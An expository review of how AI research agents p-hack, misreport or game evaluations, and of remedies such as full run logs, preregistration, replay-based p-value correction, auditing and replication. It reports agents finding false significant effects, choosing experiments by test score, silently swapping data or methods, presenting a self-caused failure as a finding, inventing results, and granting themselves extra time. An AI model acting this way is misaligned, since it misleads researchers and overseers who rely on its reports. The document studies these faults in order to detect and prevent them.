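The two studies mostly agree that a stated belief has little influence on agents, while a request to find support can have a lot. The effect also depends on the model. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reran an experiment by other researchers in which agents took on political views. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration views found a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration views found a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that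 matched its assigned view.

The newer models can still produce false findings under much milder pressure. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents to explore the data and report one "compelling, defensible finding". GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

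These rates can arise without dishonesty. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. If all 18 measurements were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in 60% of trials, even if the agent examined no subgroups. The agents often reported how much they had searched, and three of the four models corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing somewhere in the report. But the p-value they gave for the main finding was always uncorrected.

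An agent with a fixed hypothesis has less room to search, so these rates don't apply directly to systems like VERITAS. When given a fixed question about the minimum wage, GPT-6-Luna was about 1.7 times as likely to report an analysis that looked favourable as one that didn't, compared with typically 17 to 19 times in the simulated trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such preference on the minimum wage question.

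### Ten honest trails

Suppose a researcher wants to show that patients with glioblastoma live longer if their MGMT gene is methylated. In the 100 local VERITAS runs on this hypothesis, about 38% of the verdicts were YES. At that rate, ten finished runs will include at least one YES 99% of the time, and they take about 70 minutes in total. A researcher who hopes to find no effect is even more likely to get the desired verdict.

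The researcher then publishes the folder from one of the ten runs. It contains a plan written before the results, a script that reproduces the p-value, and a complete transcript. A reader can follow the path from the hypothesis to the verdict and find no false statements. Because each run has its own folder, the published one contains no trace of the other nine.

The researcher may mislead readers without intending to. People look harder for mistakes in a disappointing result than in a welcome one, and any agent's run contains something to object to. Someone who discards four runs for real but minor faults, and stops at the fifth because it "worked", may sincerely believe that only the fifth was done properly. POPPER's error control also does not account for runs discarded in this way.

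### Reporting the whole distribution

The simplest remedy is to publish all ten verdicts, which costs little. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, one agent's first analysis had a median cost of $3.17 and took 53 minutes.

The share of runs that support a hypothesis depends on the researcher's choice of models and prompts, as the Codex agents' near-unanimity on volume shows. It also gives bad analyses as much weight as good ones unless someone removes them. Seven supporting runs out of ten therefore don't make a hypothesis 70% likely to be true.

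Gao and Xiao therefore developed a second method, in which agents list the possible choices instead of discovering them by repetition. One agent lists every choice it can find in a published study. Before anyone has seen a result, a second agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and selects the method for calculating p-values. A third runs a large set of combinations of options, and a fourth checks the code.

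Gao and Xiao applied this approach to ten published studies, at a median cost of $56 and about three hours of agent time per study. In one study, the effect was positive in all 216 combinations, but it was significant in only 30% of the distinct estimates. In another, 78% of the informative combinations gave an effect in the opposite direction to the published result. They didn't choose all ten studies at random, so these cases don't show how common such problems are.

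The method can only test choices that an agent proposes. In one study, the published conclusion held in 10% of the combinations. When a model from another developer repeated the whole procedure, it did not propose one of the controls, and the figure rose to 46%. Using several models to draw up the list of choices would reduce this problem but cost more.

### Logging every run

A full list of runs would reveal the nine missing folders. Storage is cheap, and the log should include the instructions as well as the output. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. Without the prompt, a reader of a strongly confirmation-seeking run could not know that the agent was told to hide its aim.

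The hard part is making sure the list of runs is complete. A researcher who controls the log can leave runs out, and so can one who tries the analysis on another computer first. The hash chain in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol can reveal a changed entry but not a run that nobody entered. A hospital could solve much of this by allowing analysis of its data only on its own machines and recording every run automatically. It would have to build and supervise that system, and researchers would lose some privacy. This wouldn't work for a public dataset like ACDC, which people can download and analyse anywhere.

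Someone also has to read the log, and ten folders take ten times as long to check as one, so a reader might compare the plans first and open the scripts only where the plans differ.

### Registering before the model exists

In ordinary preregistration, researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect data. This works because nobody can test a plan on data that don't exist yet. If the dataset already exists, a researcher with a fast agent can run twenty analyses in private and then register the one that succeeded.

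Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to preregister studies in which a language model labels the data. The researcher tests the procedure on current models, then registers the prompts, the settings, the analysis and the criteria for an eligible future model. The study counts only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards, because nobody can have tuned the prompts to that model in advance.

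The researchers tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models had to identify AI-written reviews among scientific reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers assumed the right share was zero. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, where the second day should have fewer calories about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model 73.9% of the time for reviews and 72.7% for diaries. In a test they preregistered themselves, six of seven manipulations that succeeded on one model failed on the next.

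Chance may account for a good part of the 72.7% figure for diaries. A combination counted as a successful manipulation if at least 53% of about 100 answers favoured the second day. A model that guessed at random would reach this threshold about 31% of the time, and its successor would miss it 69% of the time even if the protocol gave no protection. Real models don't guess at random, though. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold to detect small manipulations, and also examined other thresholds.

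The main drawback is having to wait for a new model, which may turn out to be unsuitable. The wait may be short, since six eligible models appeared after the study was registered in March 2026. A more serious limitation is that the method suits only studies where the model's answers are the data. A saved script that compares two groups gives the same p-value whichever model runs it. To protect the choice of analysis, a researcher would have to register only the hypothesis and the instructions, then let a new agent choose the analysis once. The labelling experiments can't show how well that would work.

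### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues try to correct the p-value after the fact. An agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found, so they can measure how far its choice of analysis depends on the results. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value, p.
2. A program draws many random subsamples and runs the agent's saved script on each. It sorts them into favourable ones, where the p-value is at most p, and unfavourable ones.
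3. A fresh copy of the agent receives the original instructions and one of the subsamples, and chooses its own analysis. This is repeated for many subsamples of each kind.
4. The researchers count how often the fresh copies choose the original analysis. Call this share a for favourable subsamples and b for unfavourable ones.

The corrected p-value is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If there is no effect, a fraction p of datasets will give a p-value of p or lower. The numerator is therefore the probability that a dataset is this favourable and the agent chooses this analysis, and the denominator is the probability that the agent chooses it at all. If the choice doesn't depend on the results, a equals b and the p-value stays the same.

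In their minimum-wage example, GPT-6-Luna analysed a well-known survey of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. It reported that a higher minimum wage had increased employment by about three workers per restaurant, with p = 0.0252. Fresh copies chose the same analysis in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones:

0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) = 0.043

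The result is still just below 0.05. Allowing for the limited number of replays, the upper bound is 0.052, so the result fails Gunsilius and colleagues' stricter test.

In the simulated trials with no real effects, this test reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, but it is expensive. The simulations used 240 or 640 replays for each analysis, and the minimum-wage example used 3,000. A first analysis cost Gao and Xiao $3.17. At that price, 240 replays would cost about $760 and 3,000 would cost about $9,500, though the price varies greatly with the model and the task.

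The correction also reduces statistical power. The corrected test detected a real effect 49% of the time, while a test chosen in advance would detect the same effect 79% of the time. In 19 of 99 simulated trials with no effect, no replay chose the original analysis, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correction and counted the result as non-significant.

Small medical datasets are a particular problem because the theory requires subsamples much smaller than the full dataset. Most of the simulations used a tenth of the data, which would be six of the 60 patients in the VERITAS heart run. An agent given six patients would probably choose a different analysis than it would with all 60, just because the sample was so small.

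Replaying also does not solve the problem of the ten trails by itself. The method assumes that the instructions were fixed before anyone saw the data, and it corrects only for choices the agent makes within a run. If a person picks the best of ten runs, a program would have to replay that choice too. This is possible if the person follows a written rule, but not if they go by whether a run "looked right".

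### Trying to break the claim

The other remedies mostly measure or limit the freedom to choose an analysis. An adversarial search uses that freedom to look for a valid analysis or check that the claim fails. It can find problems that don't show up in a simple count of favourable results.

In one of Gao and Xiao's ten studies, the published conclusion held in 91 of 192 valid combinations. The agents then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect at a time before the treatment could have had one. They found an effect in 90 of the 91 combinations, so something other than the treatment was probably producing the result. Adding more combinations of the same kind would not have revealed this.

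Such a search also needs limits. An agent told to destroy a claim can try as many analyses as one told to support it, and will eventually find a bad one that gives the desired answer. Gao and Xiao's agents therefore judge each option before they see any estimate, but that judgement can still decide the outcome. For another study, the agents chose a strict method for calculating p-values, and none of the 180 combinations gave a significant result. When a second model chose a different method that was also defensible, 38% of them did. Settling such a dispute takes time from an expert who understands the study's design.

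The search should also cover negative verdicts. The VERITAS runs on IDH mutations and contrast enhancement all wrongly answered NO, so publishing every verdict wouldn't have helped. An agent trying to overturn that answer could have started by removing the adjustment for tumour grade.

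## What auditors find with and without the logs

An auditor, who may be a person or a model, reads the files of a finished run and looks for faults in how the agents worked. This usually takes less work than having an agent try to disprove a claim, which requires new analyses, but it succeeds only if the faults leave traces and the auditor recognises them. Luo and colleagues tested auditing on two open-source systems that write machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist.

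### A task no model could have memorised

Language models are trained on text about most public datasets, so a good score on one may come from memory. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task in which each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the correct label for a row is "accept" or "reject". For example, the rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The systems had to develop a program that learns to predict the labels from examples, and then write a paper about it.

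Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. The program learns from the training set, the researchers compare methods on the validation set, and they use the test set once, for the final score. If they choose a method by its test score, the published score will be too high, for the same reason that the lowest of 20 p-values is misleading.

Luo and colleagues looked for four faults, each in a separate experiment: choosing easy datasets, learning from the test set, reporting only the flattering metric, and choosing which experiment to report based on its test score.

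### What the two systems did

In the dataset experiment, the systems had to pick four of 20 datasets. Random five-letter names hid how hard each dataset was, but in some runs the systems could see the best previous scores, which were higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when the scores were visible, compared with 18% when the scores were hidden. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, although the order of the list changed from run to run.

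Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random to detect learning from the test set. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will be marked wrong on every flipped label, so it should score no more than 80% or 70%. A score well above that suggests the program had access to the test labels.

They found no sign of this in 20 runs of each system. But in two of Agent Laboratory's runs and five of The AI Scientist's, the system had used only part of the data or generated its own dataset. Four of those five AI Scientist runs reported scores between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory's two scores were 66% and 71%, against a limit of 70%, and would have made nobody suspicious. Neither Agent Laboratory paper disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes omitted it too.

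To test for the third fault, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid metrics to report and added errors to the test labels that lowered one metric more than the other. When the shape-based metric came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, even when the other metric gave a better result. The AI Scientist reported other metrics instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs. These choices were arbitrary rather than self-serving, but someone reading only one of the papers couldn't tell which they were.

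The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to report. Both systems use a language model to compare finished experiments. Luo and colleagues gave it sets of five experiments whose training, validation and test scores all produced the same ranking. They then reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. A system that ignores test scores should still choose the same experiment.

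| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist, original | The AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist chose the experiment with the worst validation score about half the time. Avoiding an experiment whose test score has collapsed might be sensible, since the collapse could indicate a bug, but that can't explain these choices.

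This inflates a published score more when the test set is smaller. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent. With n test items, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), and the highest of the five scores exceeds 70% by an average of 1.16 standard errors. That is about half a percentage point with the 10,000 test items used here, but more than five points with 100 patients.

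### The detection experiment

For each fault, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model from 2025. They gave it rules for recognising the fault and asked for a yes or no answer with an explanation. In one condition it received only the finished paper, and in the other it also received the logs and the code.

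The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

| Fault | Paper only: found | Paper only: false alarms | With logs and code: found | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Learning from the test set | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
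| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The false alarm rate is the share of projects without the fault that the auditor flagged anyway. For selection by test score, giving the auditor the files more than doubled the share of faults it found but didn't reduce the false alarm rate.

The published p-value, below 10⁻⁷, matches the results for the four faults combined, but not for every fault separately. For unsuitable datasets, the number of projects the auditor got right rose from 115 to 145 out of 200. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for that fault, so the improvement is still well supported.

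The experiment may not represent ordinary faults. Neither system learned from the test set by itself, so Luo and colleagues inserted that fault into the code by hand and edited the logs to match. They mention no change to the papers. If the papers stayed the same, an auditor who saw only the paper had no chance of finding the fault, whereas a real leak would have raised the reported score and might have looked suspicious. Luo and colleagues also tested the logs and code only together, so it is unclear which of the two helped more.

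Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require both for papers written by AI systems. Developers would first have to make them available. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI scientists, lists code, prompts and traces among the materials released for the first and second versions of The AI Scientist, along with random seeds for the first.

### What a flag is worth

Half of the projects in the experiment had the fault, which made each flag look more reliable than it would be if faults were rare. If a journal received 1,000 papers and 100 of them had selection bias, the auditor would find 67 of these and also flag 27% of the other 900, which is 243 papers. Only 67 of the 310 flags, or about one in five, would be right.

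| Fault, if one paper in ten has it | Flags that are right | Unflagged papers that have the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable datasets | 19% | 2.4% |
| Learning from the test set | 30% | 2.4% |
| Misused metrics | 23% | 3.6% |
| Selection by test score | 22% | 4.8% |

If a journal checked for all four faults and the false alarms were independent, a paper with none of the faults would pass all four checks only 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73 = 23% of the time. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would then reject about three quarters of the papers with none of these faults.

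The flags are still useful for deciding what to read first. An editor who checks the 310 flagged papers will find 67 with selection bias, compared with about 31 in a random sample of the same size. The flags are also more reliable when the fault is common. If a system is designed to choose experiments by test score, perhaps half of its papers have the fault, and 71% of the flags would be right.

All these figures describe one model with one set of instructions. A newer model would probably do better, but its false-alarm rate would have to be measured on runs whose faults are already known. The auditor that rejected a third of the runs in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues needs the same test. The figures also don't show how well a person would do with the same files.

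### People reading the record

Several studies have examined how people check agents' work, mostly on everyday computer tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. They used it for three tasks, such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result, even though the participants could inspect and correct every step. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

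The same researchers then designed a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another twelve people, participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With so few people these estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that users' confidence is an unreliable way to judge a display.

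People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by calling the agent's process "reasonable". In an earlier comparison of three designs, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary of the requirements. A plan with sensible steps can therefore make a reader less likely to notice that the agent carried out one of them badly.

This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for evidence oneself. A person may overlook a problem because the system didn't report it, or accept the system's answer despite evidence against it. A folder from a hypothesis test contains many things that reassure a reader, such as a completed plan, a critic's approval and a list of passed checks. An auditor model adds to that reassurance, because a reader may take the absence of a flag as proof that a paper is sound.

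*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. For a hypothesis test, a generic check would be rerunning the script to see that it finishes. It would be more useful to count the patients in each group of the original table and compare the counts with the results file.

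Better displays help people find information. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that eight people answered questions about an agent's output files 74 seconds faster with a new interface than with an existing one, though they were looking things up rather than finding mistakes. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a workflow diagram helped more clearly with spotting errors that changed the workflow's structure than with a case in which the agent had mistaken a fictional place for a real one in Europe. Even a reader who followed every step of that run would need to know that the place doesn't exist to catch the error.

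*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the study closest to laboratory practice, examined people and agents working together on X-ray experiments. In three experiments, the human caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the detected errors made by one group of agents. These shares leave out errors that everyone missed. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human noticed results that made no physical sense. The agents also corrected the human, who had said in one experiment that there were no data yet when the files were already on disk.

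None of these studies gave scientists the complete record of a finished data analysis with known faults and measured both how many faults the scientists found and how long they took. That experiment would be fairly easy to run with the VERITAS folders, since Stoffl and colleagues already know which runs went wrong.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

An agent's transcript contains text from ordinary software, such as the output of a script, and text from the language model, including the reasons it gives for choosing a test or dropping a patient. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations may not reflect the process that led to the answer.

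A model writes its reasoning the same way it writes any other text, by predicting what should come next. Developers train it to produce text that leads to good answers or that people approve of. This training can make the reasoning useful, but the reasoning may still omit some of what influenced the model's decision. The model can also give a plausible justification for a decision that had another cause.

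Agent Laboratory usually chose the four datasets at the top of the list, whatever reasons appeared in its plan. This pattern is hard to detect in a single transcript. Luo and colleagues found it only because they had shuffled the list and compared hundreds of runs. They found the influence of test scores in a similar way, by changing the scores and seeing that the choice changed.

A reader with only one run has to rely more on code and outputs. Suppose an agent gets p = 0.07, removes two patients, saying their scans are blurred, and then gets p = 0.04. The stated reason may be true, but the reader can check what happened without trusting it. The order of the log entries shows that the agent removed the patients after seeing the first p-value, the code shows which patients it removed, and the scans show whether it kept others that were just as blurred.

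Agents' notes about events can also be wrong. In three of the five research runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), after software shortened the agent's conversation to save space, the agent responded a second time to an old message telling it to resume work and gave itself up to 260 seconds of extra time. The researchers took all their times from the records of a separate management agent.

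The reasons agents give are still worth reading, because agents sometimes describe their own shortcuts. The GenoMAS agent that assigned patients to groups at random recorded doing so. A statement like that is a good reason to check the code, but its absence doesn't show that the run was sound.

### Models that judge their own work

People have little time to read logs, so developers often have models check them. This is riskier when a model judges its own output. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce astronomy research, keeps the agents that do the work out of the judging because agents tend to approve their own results too readily.

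Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models some of its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the report would have been misled about the models, but the settings and the empty answers pointed to the text limit as the cause.

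*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up with newer models, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An auditor built on the same model as the agents may overlook the same mistakes they did. A model from another developer is a safer choice, though it could still miss some of them.

An agent can catch another agent's false results when it has clear instructions and access to the files. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent had instructions to double-check such work and caught all five before they reached the final paper.

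The reviews of the finished papers are harder to interpret. One reviewing agent, which saw only the PDF, never recommended acceptance, and human experts also rejected both papers. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same record. Without good papers in the test, nobody can calculate the agent's false-alarm rate.

### Examining whole systems from outside

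Kirgis and colleagues avoided ordinary peer review, in which a developer can submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. The agents completed the engineering, but the researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

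One expert wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model output and all the code the agents had committed, and found no evidence of hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had begun with ambitious claims, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them too early. Both judgements can be right, since the agents changed direction after seeing results but did so openly. Before the experiment, 7 of 11 surveyed collaborators had expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but the logs did not support that suspicion.

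Grading took experts days, so the study covers only two papers. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred way of answering the question. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, so those problems weren't peculiar to one model.

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report four attempts to produce a paper with their own system of six agents, three of which failed. In one failed attempt, the plan was to use a new method of planning ahead in a simulated world. After only 1% of the training steps, the coding agent replaced the method with a simpler, well-known one and described the change as more efficient. A paper based on the plan would have described an experiment that never took place, but anyone could have discovered the switch by comparing the plan with the code.

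The fourth attempt led to one of the 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors. The paper also passed the conference's code audit. People had stopped most of the failed experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the text, so the success doesn't show what the agents would have published by themselves.

Broader comparisons also found serious weaknesses. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* cites a preprint from January 2026 in which none of eight open-source systems completed a full research cycle. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) gave several systems the same question about web agents, and data-to-paper was among three that performed at the lowest level. However, language models judged the systems, and Ifargan and colleagues built data-to-paper to analyse datasets, so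 the test is weak evidence of how well it does that.

Experts' ratings of individual statements can be more informative than a verdict on a whole paper. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* cites an evaluation of Kosmos, a system that analyses data and searches the literature over many rounds. Independent scientists rated 79.4% of the statements in its reports as accurate. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a report with ten statements would have no errors only about 10% of the time.

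### Running the analysis again

Some checks don't require anyone to interpret a log. *Towards a General-Purpose Replication Tool for Scientific Research* (Liu, Tjiaranata and Tan, July 2026) describes a tool called VERITAS, which is unrelated to the system of the same name for heart and brain scans. The user supplies a paper, its code or both. Coding agents then list the paper's claims, run the methods, repairing the code where necessary, and compare each claim with the new results. The user gets the repaired code, a score that gives more weight to important claims, and a log that rates how serious each repair was.

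On 65 papers from computer science, social science, medicine and astrophysics, the tool did better on every measure than two versions of Claude Code running on the same model. The log of repairs is especially useful because a repair can change the result. Updating an outdated software library is usually harmless, but changing how a script handles missing patients may not be. An agent with access to the published number could keep making repairs until the script produces it. Hiding the number until the code runs would reduce this risk.

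The starting material partly determines what a replication can reveal. If the tool reran the saved code from a run in which The AI Scientist used invented data, it would probably get the same near-perfect score. If it had only the paper and the real dataset, it would have to write new code, and the score would fall to 70% or 80% at most. The second approach takes more work and leaves more room for legitimate differences, but it exposes the undisclosed change of data.

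Neither rerunning the saved script nor writing new code from an accurate description of the analysis would have corrected the VERITAS verdict on IDH mutations. The script would return the same coefficient, and the new code would also adjust for tumour grade.
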